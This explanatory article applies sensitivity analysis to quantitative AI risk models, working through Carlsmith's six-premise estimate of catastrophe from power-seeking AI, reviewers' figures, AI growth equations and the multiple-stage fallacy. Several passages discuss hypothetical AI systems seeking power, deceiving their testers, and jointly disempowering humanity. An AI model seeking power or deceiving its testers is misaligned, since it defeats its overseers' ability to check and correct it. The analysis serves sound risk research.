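# Sensitivity analysis of quantitative AI risk and takeoff models

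## What the models are and how their inputs are varied

Sensitivity analysis identifies which of a model's inputs, or parameters, account for the uncertainty in its output. Nuclear engineers and climate modellers have long used it. AI forecasters now use it too, because their models turn uncertain inputs into striking outputs, such as the probability that AI causes a catastrophe or the year in which AI takes over most programming. Two careful people can put different but defensible numbers into the same model and get very different results, and a sensitivity analysis shows which inputs explain the difference.

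Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, distinguish sensitivity analysis from uncertainty analysis, which measures how uncertain a prediction is without attributing that uncertainty to particular inputs. Modellers often confuse the two. In economics, "sensitivity analysis" often means what Saltelli and colleagues call uncertainty analysis, a check that a result holds under other modelling choices.

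The AI models fall into two families. The first estimates the chance of a catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to it. The second uses growth equations from economics to project how fast AI will improve. Forecasters use the second family to study takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at key work to far beyond it.

### Multiplying the steps

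A probability decomposition starts from an event that is hard to judge directly and breaks it into steps that all have to happen. The analyst gives each step a probability and multiplies. The chain rule of probability justifies the multiplication:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Every probability after the first is conditional, meaning it is the chance of that step if all the earlier steps have happened. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, builds an estimate of this kind from six premises.

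It is easy to use unconditional probabilities by mistake. Suppose a company has a 50% chance of building a product and a 30% chance overall of selling it. Multiplying the two gives 15%, which is wrong because the company can only sell what it has built. Its chance of selling the product if it builds it is 60%, and 0.5 × 0.6 gives the correct 30%. The chain rule holds for any events, even dependent ones, as long as each later probability is conditional on the earlier steps, so a bad estimate comes from the numbers or the list of steps.

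In a conjunctive estimate, every listed step must happen. In a disjunctive estimate, any one of several routes is enough, so the probability is one minus the chance that all of them fail. Two independent routes with a 10% chance each give 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%.

### An equation for research

Growth models of AI mostly descend from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity. Applied to AI, it reads:

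dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of AI technology, such as how much useful work AI software does per unit of computing power. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A rises. R is research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. Most of the argument depends on the other two symbols, λ and β.

λ (lambda) measures duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the research effort doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the speed by only about 41%, because many of the extra researchers repeat what somebody else is already doing. Economists call this stepping on toes.

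β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Its effect is clearer after dividing both sides by A, which turns speed into a growth rate: (dA/dt)/A = δ R^λ A^(−β). This is the form that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call the Jones law of motion. If β is 0, the growth rate depends on effort alone, and a fixed team keeps A growing at a steady percentage for ever. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same team can deliver. The best-known evidence that β is above zero comes from ordinary industry. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that doubling the density of computer chips every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

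For A to grow at a constant rate, R^λ therefore has to grow as fast as A^β, so A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of R. With λ at 0.5 and β at 1, research effort R has to quadruple for every doubling of A.

AI enters when the researchers are themselves AI systems. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) has the step in its simplest form: in that paper the amount of AI labour is the computing power devoted to research, C, multiplied by efficiency, A. Putting C × A in place of R gives

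dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Now A drives its own growth. With computing power fixed, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), so it climbs as A climbs if λ is larger than β, and fades if λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β, which goes by the name of returns to software when A is the efficiency of AI software, decides between the two, and the dividing line is 1. (Notation varies. Erdil and colleagues write r for λ/β, while *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. The threshold is 1 on both definitions, but the values differ elsewhere.)

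To forecast with such a model, the analyst picks starting values, steps the equation forward in time and notes when A crosses a chosen level. The inputs are λ, β, the growth of computing power and any others the model contains.

Historical estimates of a growth model's inputs, λ and β, are very uncertain, partly because they depend on what counts as research effort. Erdil and colleagues note that for progress in computer chess, one could count only the people working on the leading engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. In a young field the narrow count usually grows much faster, and faster growth in effort for the same progress means a lower estimate of λ/β. Erdil and colleagues also report that often no measure of effort fits the data significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect (λ = 0).

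### Moving one input at a time

One-at-a-time analysis is a very common way to test a model, and the easiest to follow. The analyst gives every input a central value and a range, then moves each input in turn to the bottom and top of its range, keeping the others at their central values, and records the output. *A Practical Guide to Sensitivity Analysis of a Large-scale Computer Simulation Model* (Morton, Tejada and Zolan, 2014) describes the procedure for a nuclear power station's safety model. It shows the results in a tornado diagram, a stack of horizontal bars with the longest on top.

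A toy decomposition has three steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, each conditional on the earlier ones. The output is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045, or 4.5%.

The model multiplies its factors together, so raising any one of them by a tenth of its own value raises the output by a tenth, to 0.0495, and halving any one halves the output. Equal relative changes to the inputs of a pure product always have equal effects, so comparing those effects can't show which input matters most.

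Now move each factor by ten percentage points in either direction instead.

| Step | Central value | Range tried | Output | Width of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.040 to 0.050 | 0.010 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.036 to 0.054 | 0.018 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.09 | 0.090 |

A given percentage-point change in the third step moves the output nine times as far as the same change in the first. Changing one factor moves the output by that change times the product of the other two, which is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for the third step and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for the first. When changes are measured in percentage points, smaller factors therefore always appear more influential.

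Ten points is a strange range to give all three steps, because it is a mild adjustment to the first but takes the third from impossible to twice as likely. Suppose the analyst has good evidence on the third step and would consider only values from 0.08 to 0.12, while the first is nearly guesswork and could be anything from 0.3 to 1.0. Varying the third step now moves the output between 0.036 and 0.054, and varying the first moves it between 0.015 and 0.050. The first step therefore tops the diagram, although the model hasn't changed. Morton and colleagues warn that the ranges have to be commensurate because they affect which inputs look most important.

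Changing one input at a time also misses interactions, where the effect of changing two inputs together differs from the sum of their separate effects. Choosing different ranges does not fix this. Raising the second step from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.009 to the output, and raising the third from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.045. Raising both adds 0.063, which is 0.009 more than the sum of the separate changes. The method also misses the extremes. With all three steps at the top of their ranges, the output is 0.12, while the highest figure in the table is 0.09.

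Varying one input at a time misses a larger share of the possible input combinations as the number of inputs grows. Saltelli and colleagues represent the combinations of three inputs as a cube. The points reached by varying one input at a time all lie within the sphere that fits inside it, which takes up about half the cube's volume. With ten inputs, the corresponding share is 0.25%.

### Moving all the inputs together

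Monte Carlo simulation varies all the inputs at once across their full ranges. The analyst assigns each input a range and a distribution over it, draws a random value for every input, runs the model, records the output, and repeats this thousands of times. The outputs form a distribution, which can be summarized by its average, its spread or the share of runs above some threshold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, draws six inputs 200,000 times and records for each draw whether AI progress keeps accelerating without growth in computing power or human staff.

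In the toy example, if each of the three steps independently takes any value within ten percentage points of its centre, with all values equally likely, the average output is still 0.045. The standard deviation, a measure of typical distance from that average, is about 0.027.

A Monte Carlo run on its own is an uncertainty analysis. To share out the spread among the inputs, analysts commonly use indices that carry the name of the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. The first-order Sobol index of an input Xᵢ is

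Sᵢ = V[E(Y | Xᵢ)] / V(Y)

where Y is the output, E an average and V a variance, the square of the standard deviation. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021), in *sensobol*, explain the top line with a scatterplot. Plot the output of every run against the value that one input took in that run, cut the plot into narrow vertical strips and average the output within each strip. If the averages rise and fall a great deal from strip to strip, the input has a strong effect of its own. If they form a flat line, it has none. Dividing by the total variance turns the result into a share, namely the share of the output's variance that one would expect to vanish on learning that input exactly.

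In the toy example, the three indices are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.93. With the other set of ranges (0.3 to 1.0, 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.08 to 0.12, again with all values equally likely), they are 0.77, 0.11 and 0.11. So the more sophisticated method depends on the ranges just as much. The shape of the distribution matters as well as its width. According to *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020), changing the assumed distributions of inputs can reorder their Sobol indices.

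In both versions the indices add up to slightly less than 1, and the remainder, about 2% of the variance, is interaction between inputs. Interaction can be much larger when the output is a yes or a no, as it is in Tadepalli's simulation. For example, if an event happens only when two independent coin tosses both come up heads, each toss alone accounts for a third of the variance, and the last third is interaction. For such cases analysts compute a total-order index, which measures an input's own effect plus every interaction it takes part in. A total-order index well above the first-order one shows that the input interacts with others.

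The standard decomposition of variance assumes independent inputs, but the inputs to a judgement about AI are often dependent. Suppose an analyst is unsure whether AI systems are hard to control in general, and two steps in the analyst's model both depend on this. Each step has probability 0.1 if control is easy and 0.9 if it is hard, and the two cases are equally likely. Drawing the steps separately gives an average product of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Drawing them together gives the average of 0.01 and 0.81, which is 0.41. Nuclear regulators call this problem the state-of-knowledge correlation. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission manual on probabilistic risk assessments, tell analysts to correlate any probabilities that they estimated from the same data.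 Puy and colleagues also note that variance may be a poor summary of uncertainty when the output is highly skewed. Small probabilities of catastrophe tend to be skewed in this way, with most runs near zero and a few far above.

### Doubt about the model itself

The methods described so far vary the numbers in a model but keep its structure fixed. Structural uncertainty is doubt about the model's equations or its list of steps. *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model* (2020), a paper on heart simulations, describes it as uncertainty about "the form of the governing equations" rather than the parameter values.

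In a decomposition, the usual structural worry is a missing route. Suppose nobody listed a second path to catastrophe, independent of the three-step path and with a probability of 0.03. The true probability of catastrophe is then 1 − 0.955 × 0.97, or about 0.074, while the model gives 0.045. The Sobol indices of the three listed steps would be unchanged, so they would not reveal the omission. Drouin and colleagues call such gaps completeness uncertainty, and distinguish contributors that analysts knowingly leave out from those that nobody has thought of. Analysts can put a bound on the first kind, but for the second the manual falls back on safety margins.

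In a growth model, the equation itself is in doubt. The Jones form treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always match one brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research and proposes a model in which research consists of many separate tasks, only some of which AI can do. Changing λ or β in the Jones form cannot reproduce this model.

The line between a model's structure and its parameter values is not always sharp. Erdil and colleagues note that setting β to 0 and λ to 1 in the Jones equation reproduces a quite different theory of growth, Paul Romer's from 1990, in which a constant number of researchers can sustain growth indefinitely. An analyst who lets β range down to zero is therefore testing a rival theory. Drouin and colleagues acknowledge that changing parameter values can amount to a subtle change in the form of the model, though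 in practice they treat parameter uncertainty and structural uncertainty differently.

Morton and colleagues list three sources of error in a simulation: too few random draws, uncertain inputs, and a model that does not match the world. These are treated differently because different things reduce them. More draws reduce only the first. Better data or expert judgement reduces the second. Data and judgement help with the third only if there are competing models to choose between, so someone has to build at least one other model and run it on the same question.

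## Carlsmith's six-premise estimate and how each number moves it

Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on risks from advanced AI. He estimates the probability of a catastrophe by 2070 in which humanity permanently loses power to AI systems that seek power even though nobody intended them to. He gives a probability and a short justification for each step of his argument, so a reader who disagrees can change a number and see how that affects the overall estimate.

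Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

Each of the six premises carries a probability that assumes the earlier ones hold:

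1. Timelines (65%): by 2070 it becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
2. Incentives (80%): there are strong incentives to build them.
3. Alignment difficulty (40%): it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. High-impact failures (65%): some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
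5. Disempowerment (40%): this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe (95%): that loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly that it destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had.

The product is 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%.

Carlsmith supports some of these numbers with much more argument than others. Most of the report concerns premises 2 to 5. For timelines, he relies on his own forecast and other work at Open Philanthropy, and invites readers to substitute their own estimates. He admits he hasn't thought very much about the 95% for the catastrophe premise.

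The 40% for alignment difficulty is probably the hardest to interpret. Carlsmith expects a fully aligned APS system to be very difficult to build, but for this premise a system only has to avoid seeking power in the situations it actually encounters, and its owners can restrict those situations. He is also unsure how often a dangerous system would look attractive to deploy, since ordinary testing should expose many problems unless the system deceives its testers.

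### Raising and lowering each premise

Raising a premise of probability p to certainty multiplies the total by 1/p.

| Premise | Probability | Chance that it and all earlier premises hold | Multiplier if certain | Total if certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 65% | 1.54 | 7.9% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 52% | 1.25 | 6.4% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 21% | 2.5 | 12.8% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 13.5% | 1.54 | 7.9% |
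| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 2.5 | 12.8% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 1.05 | 5.4% |

The probabilities for alignment difficulty and disempowerment have the most room to rise, and setting both to 100% raises the overall estimate to 32%. Setting the catastrophe premise alone to 100% adds only about 0.3 percentage points.

Although raising one premise can increase the total only by a limited amount, lowering any premise to zero makes the total zero. The catastrophe premise therefore matters little to people who share Carlsmith's view that losing power to AI would be terrible, but someone who thinks the AI systems might well build a good future, and puts the premise at 50%, roughly halves the total.

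The running product of Carlsmith's numbers also implies a 13.5% chance that misaligned AI does more than $1 trillion of damage by 2070, over two and a half times his estimate for catastrophe.

### Carlsmith's own checks

Carlsmith got about 1% with low-end values for the premises and about 40% with high-end values. Extreme values aren't needed to span that range. Six equal premises of 46% multiply to about 1%, six of 61% to about 5%, and six of 86% to about 40%.

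Carlsmith also drew each premise's probability at random from a range, which gave a narrower spread because independent draws rarely put all six premises at the same end of their ranges. He warns that this sampling misses some correlations, which are probably strong among premises 3, 4 and 5. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood and the considerations he had in mind.

An appendix restates the argument with three premises, dropping the incentives step and merging the last three steps into one. The values are 65%, 35% and 20%, and their product is about 4.6%. Strictly, this version should come out a little higher than the original, because it also covers catastrophes that happen without strong incentives. The small discrepancy gives a fair idea of how roughly Carlsmith rounded.

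He then restated both versions in terms of the chance that each step fails to happen. This gives about a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe, which has to agree with the original because every new figure is one minus an old one. As a check, the exercise can only expose a number that looks wrong when stated the other way round, but it also helps show where the safe outcomes come from. Of the 95 percentage points, 35 come from nobody being able to build APS systems by 2070, 13 from weak incentives and 31 from alignment being manageable. Only about 16 come from worlds in which alignment is hard and things go acceptably anyway. Carlsmith doubts that the restatements do much against bias, because by then he was used to thinking in six premises.

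Finally, he concedes that the 5% is a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070. It omits cases where researchers build APS systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives, where someone deploys a dangerous system by accident, or where systems that fall short of the APS definition seek power. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for these. He also leaves out other kinds of catastrophe, such as AI giving power to the wrong people.

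### The rise to more than 10%

Carlsmith's estimate roughly doubled within a year. In a March 2022 talk, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, he put it above 10% and said he had become more worried, especially about premises 2 to 5, but he had not settled on new values. A note he added to the report in May 2022 also puts the total above 10%. He doesn't appear to have published new values for the premises since, although he has written *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)* for an Oxford University Press collection.

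If the timelines and catastrophe premises stayed where they were, alignment difficulty or disempowerment must have gone up, because raising incentives and high-impact failures to certainty would bring the total to only 9.9%. Moving both alignment difficulty and disempowerment from 40% to 56% would be enough to reach the new total. So would smaller increases in all four premises, to about 95% for incentives, 47% for alignment difficulty, 77% for high-impact failures and 47% for disempowerment. This is rough, because the new total may include some allowance for catastrophes outside the six premises.

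### Timelines and incentives in 2026

Setting the probabilities of the first two premises to 100% and leaving the other four at their 2021 values gives 9.9%. This update is sensible only if the first two premises have come true and knowing this doesn't change the other four probabilities.

The incentives premise is the easier one to judge. Carlsmith's 20% doubt came mainly from the possibility that planning and strategic awareness would not be very useful, so that collections of narrow, specialised systems would handle most tasks. Instead, AI companies now compete to sell agents that accept a goal, plan and work on it for hours, and many customers buy them. A sceptic could still argue that these agents lack the kind of planning that makes power attractive, but that objection applies more to alignment difficulty than to incentives.

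The probability of the timelines premise depends on how one reads the definition of APS systems. On a loose reading, the best systems of late 2026 already qualify or come close, because they carry out long plans and outperform leading specialists on some scientific and technical problems. Carlsmith notes that the worry behind his argument may apply only if AI takes over more of human thinking than the definition requires. On that stricter reading the premise is still a forecast, though with 44 years left until 2070 it would be odd to keep it at 65%.

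On a loose reading, fairly modest systems count, so doubt about whether far more powerful ones will follow should instead lower the probabilities of later premises, most obviously disempowerment.

Early arrival has the opposite effect. Carlsmith set alignment difficulty at 40% partly on the grounds that 50 years is a long time in which to make progress. If APS systems arrive in the 2020s, researchers will have had only a fraction of that time before people start relying on them. This seems a good reason to raise the 40%, which would put the result well above 9.9%. The illustrative 2022 values already multiply to about 10%, and making the first two premises certain raises that to about 16%.

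Some of this increase was predictable. On the 2021 numbers, there was a 65% chance of learning that APS systems were feasible, which would raise the total to 7.9%, and a 35% chance of learning that they were not, which would cut it to zero. The probability-weighted average is the original 5.1%. Carlsmith explains in a separate essay that someone who faces a small risk that depends on a likely event can expect to become more worried before becoming less so, but only up to a limit. Confirming the first two premises would raise the total to 9.9%, and any increase beyond that would need new evidence about alignment, damage or disempowerment.

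### Where the reviewers disagree

Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review a draft and give their own estimates for the six premises. Carlsmith published twelve of these reviews, including two he added later, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). The table covers the ten reviewers who gave enough numbers to multiply step by step, with Carlsmith for comparison. The last two columns are products of the reviewers' own figures.

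| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Product if 1 and 2 are certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 63% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 51% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 23% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 28% |
| *Carlsmith* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | 10% |
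| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 8% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | 1.7% | 21% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00015% |

Two reviewers don't fit the table. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about AI, merged the later steps and gave a total above 77%. An anonymous computer scientist left out alignment difficulty and gave a total below 0.001%.

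Taking logarithms turns the product of the six premises into a sum, so the variation in the reviewers' totals can be divided among the premises. Each premise's share is the covariance of its logarithm with the total's logarithm, divided by the variance of the total's logarithm. Among the eight reviewers other than Thorstad who gave all six values, disempowerment and alignment difficulty account for about 25% each, timelines for 20%, high-impact failures for 17%, catastrophe for 11% and incentives for less than 2%. Adding Thorstad, whose total is tens of thousands of times smaller than the next lowest, raises the combined share of alignment difficulty and disempowerment to 84%. The exact shares are not very reliable because they come from only eight or nine invited reviewers. Still, the reviewers disagree most about the same two premises that have the most room to raise Carlsmith's own figure.

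The reviewers' reasons are mostly about how people would respond. Aschenbrenner put disempowerment at 20% because he expected correction to be fairly easy. He thought that with many competing parties, good cybersecurity, control over computing power and help from other AI systems, people could contain misaligned AI unless it improved extremely fast or many systems kept up a coordinated deception. Kokotajlo put the same premise at 95% because he thought it would very likely be too late by the time AI had done $1 trillion of damage. On alignment difficulty, Garfinkel thought developers might find it easy in practice to select for systems that don't seek power.

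Some of the disagreement over single premises comes from reviewers applying similar views to different premises. Anonymous 1 was optimistic that early accidents would prompt a strong response, and so gave high-impact failures (premise 4) 10% and disempowerment (premise 5) 90%. Aschenbrenner expressed a similar optimism mainly in the disempowerment premise. Multiplying the two premises gives 9% for Anonymous 1 and 13% for Aschenbrenner, much closer than their estimates for either premise alone. Soares raised a related objection, that AI could do enormous damage and still be correctable only within a narrow range of ability.

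The last column shows the estimates if the first two premises have come true. Wallace's changes most, from under 2% to 21%, because nearly all of Wallace's optimism was about timelines. Excluding Thorstad, the highest product in the table is over 100 times the lowest, and the ratio falls to 37 once timelines and incentives are certain. Wallace would probably not accept the new figure, though. Wallace suspected that nobody would build APS systems without first understanding AI goals well, so their arrival would be a reason to lower the estimate for alignment difficulty.

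Two reviewers also doubted the totals they got by multiplying their own premise probabilities. In the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Garfinkel was surprised that his came to 0.4% and said he would have predicted a couple of percent. Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 65%, well above his product of 44%, partly because he was concerned that multiplying many steps biases the answer downward.

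### Instrumental convergence

Thorstad's figures of 0.1% for alignment difficulty and 0.5% for disempowerment are the most extreme in the table. Substituting only the first into Carlsmith's estimate cuts the total from 5% to about 0.013%. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues against the idea that both premises rely on.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will all tend to want it. Thorstad separates three versions. The weakest is that power would make many goals easier to achieve. A stronger one is that many intelligent agents would pursue power. The strongest is that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad accepts that money would help with many personal goals, but wouldn't rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because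 other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. An agent that also values other things won't necessarily sacrifice them for power.

The risk then depends on how badly misaligned AI systems will be. A system that slightly overvalues green tea is misaligned in a sense, but it poses no threat. Thorstad argues that the usual evidence concerns small errors in simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. Modern language models understand what people mean far better. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not and gave the right moral reasons.

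This test is weak evidence. A model that describes the right choice in a conversation may choose differently midway through a long task that rewards something else, and Carlsmith's scenario involves systems much more capable than GPT-4o. The point about degree is stronger. Carlsmith's argument requires AI systems to seek power on a scale that ends in human disempowerment, and examples of agents hoarding keys do little to establish that.

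But Carlsmith may not need the strongest version of instrumental convergence. The high-impact failures premise requires $1 trillion of damage, which systems with limited ambitions could cause. The disempowerment premise concerns the combined effect of many systems. In his talk, Carlsmith compared it to humans' position over chimpanzees, which no single human set out to win. Many AI systems that each want a moderate amount of power could conceivably leave people with very little, though Carlsmith would still have to explain why they wouldn't stop short of that or restrain one another.

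Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments fail to establish the strong claim, not that the claim is false. How much a reader should lower the numbers therefore depends on their reasons for them. A reader whose 40% for disempowerment came entirely from instrumental convergence has good reason to cut it, and halving it would lower Carlsmith's original total to 2.6%. A reader who was mainly worried about careless companies and slow governments has less reason to change the 40%.

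## The multiple-stage fallacy and the replies to it

Kokotajlo worries that multiplying many steps biases an answer downward. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described this problem as the "multiple-stage fallacy" in a March 2016 Facebook post. Someone lists the stages an event has to pass through, gives each one a probability, and multiplies them to get a small number. Yudkowsky objects that this can make almost any event look unlikely, including events that go on to happen, because a long enough list makes any product small. If he is right, Carlsmith's 5% is probably too low, and so is a 2023 estimate of a 0.4% chance that transformative AI arrives by 2043.

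### Silver's six stages

Yudkowsky's main example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. A later version of the critique, *Multiple stage fallacy* on the explanatory website Arbital, lists the six stages Silver thought Trump had to survive: the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, and six 50% chances multiply to about 1.6%.

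By March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's numbers implied a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 74%. He won. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, Silver later wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", apart from some early scepticism about Jeb Bush. Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* argues that forecasters could have recognised Trump as a serious contender sometime between July 2015 and January 2016.

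Trump's victory doesn't show that 2% was a bad estimate in August 2015, because unlikely things sometimes happen. The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence, though people betting in March knew more than that Trump had passed four stages. They also knew the margins and which rivals had dropped out. Silver's 25% was in effect an average over all the ways Trump might have got that far, so it is compatible with 74% in a few strong cases. But the average would then also have to include many cases in which Trump won the early contests and was still a clear underdog, and that is hard to believe of a candidate who had already beaten most of the field.

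Silver could have kept the 2% total and still agreed with the market by giving the last two stages a combined probability of 74% and the first four about 2.7% combined, or roughly 40% each. Arbital accepts that a low starting probability may have been reasonable but faults Silver for making the later stages as hard as the early ones.

### Steps that share a hidden cause

Yudkowsky's most important charge is that people multiply the wrong probabilities. They have to estimate the chance of each later stage given that every earlier stage went well. He suspects that Silver judged the last two stages by imagining the Trump of August 2015, instead of a Trump who had just made it through the previous four.

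As in the earlier example about how hard AI is to control, steps may share a cause, and the error this produces grows with the number of steps. Suppose an event needs six steps, and a hidden fact gives each step a 90% chance if it is favourable and a 10% chance if it is not. The two cases are equally likely, so any single step, considered alone, has a 50% chance. Multiplying the six 50% chances gives 1.6%.

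The correct answer is 27%. With a favourable fact all six steps succeed 53% of the time, with an unfavourable one they almost never do, and the average of the two is just under 27%. The chain rule gives the same answer if each probability takes account of the earlier successes:

| Step | Chance of this step, given all earlier steps | Chance that every step so far has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
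| 2 | 82% | 41% |
| 3 | 89% | 37% |
| 4 | 90% | 33% |
| 5 | 90% | 30% |
| 6 | 90% | 27% |

A single success makes the favourable case 90% likely, and a second makes it 99% likely. After four successes, the chance that the remaining two steps succeed is therefore 81%, not 25%. Betting markets treated Trump in roughly this way.

Carlsmith's reviewers may differ over a hidden fact of this kind. Kokotajlo, Lifland and the first anonymous reviewer gave the three highest probabilities for both alignment difficulty and disempowerment. Perhaps they all doubt that people will cope well with powerful AI. For a reader who can't decide between them and the optimists, the two premises are linked, because if alignment proves hard, the pessimists look more credible and the reader's probability of disempowerment should rise.

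Knowing about the problem doesn't solve it. Yudkowsky thinks that people who imagine passing four stages change their minds much less than people who watch it happen. A commenter on his post illustrates this with the software engineer Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. Kaufman used about 30 probabilities, which implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, that would also make it likelier that somebody had developed the technology for revival. An analyst would have to think of such explanations and adjust for them at every one of the 30 steps.

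Ignoring dependence between stages can also make the product of their probabilities too high. For example, if AI caused $1 trillion of damage, governments might respond so forcefully that disempowerment became less likely.

### Routes missing from the list

If an event can also happen by a route that isn't on the list, multiplying the steps gives only a lower bound.

Suppose again that an event needs six steps, each with a 50% chance, but this time the steps are independent. If there is a 50% chance of finding a way around any step that fails, the chance of getting past each step is 75%. The chance of getting past all six is then 18%, compared with 1.6% if there were no way around a failed step.

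According to Arbital, the sixth stage in Silver's list was unnecessary. It was meant to be a fight at the party convention, but Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage that no fight took place. Treating the sixth stage as automatic doubles Silver's answer to about 3%, which is still very low. Yudkowsky accordingly says in his original post that missing alternatives were not critical in Silver's case, although he had often seen them matter elsewhere.

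Unlisted routes don't always add much. Carlsmith allowed only a percentage point or two for the ones he could think of.

### Probabilities that drift toward the middle

Many people are reluctant to call anything 99% likely, especially if they have read about overconfidence. Yudkowsky points out that the market's 74% for Trump required something like a 90% chance of winning enough delegates and then an 80% chance of surviving the convention. He thinks those figures would have sounded rash without a market to support them.

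Reluctance to assign high probabilities lowers the estimate more as the list of steps grows. An analyst who never goes above 90% can't give a ten-step event more than a 35% chance, however likely the event really is. With 24 steps at 95% each, the product is 29%. Reaching 90% would take about 99.6% per step, or about one failure in 230 tries. In conversation, people might call both 95% and 99.6% "almost certain", but over 24 steps the difference raises the event's probability from 29% to 90%. Yudkowsky adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

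The critique doesn't make clear that the direction of this bias depends on the true values. Suppose an analyst's estimates always fall halfway between the truth and 50%. If six steps are each 90% likely, the analyst puts each at 70%, and the product falls from 53% to 12%. But if four steps are 90% likely and two are only 2% likely, the 2% becomes 26%, and the product rises from 0.03% to 1.6%. Estimates pulled toward 50% therefore make likely events look unlikely, and can make nearly impossible events look only improbable. Someone who agrees with Thorstad's figures of 0.1% and 0.5% for two of Carlsmith's premises would see Carlsmith's 40% for each as an example of the second error.

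### Kaufman's defence

Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should reason this way, which is a much stronger claim than his three charges support. Multiplying is still valid if the conditional probabilities and the list of steps are right. The question is how often people get them right, and whether they do better with another method.

Yudkowsky also used Jeff Kaufman's cryonics estimate as an example, calling it "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replies that all his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote explained. He judged it unlikely, for instance, that simulating a frozen brain would be too expensive, because a world that had got that far would almost certainly have cheap and powerful computers. He saw one main route to revival and gave the obvious alternative, repairing the frozen body itself, less than 0.1%. He also rejects the charge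 of motivated scepticism, since he wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance how probable it would have to be for him to sign up.

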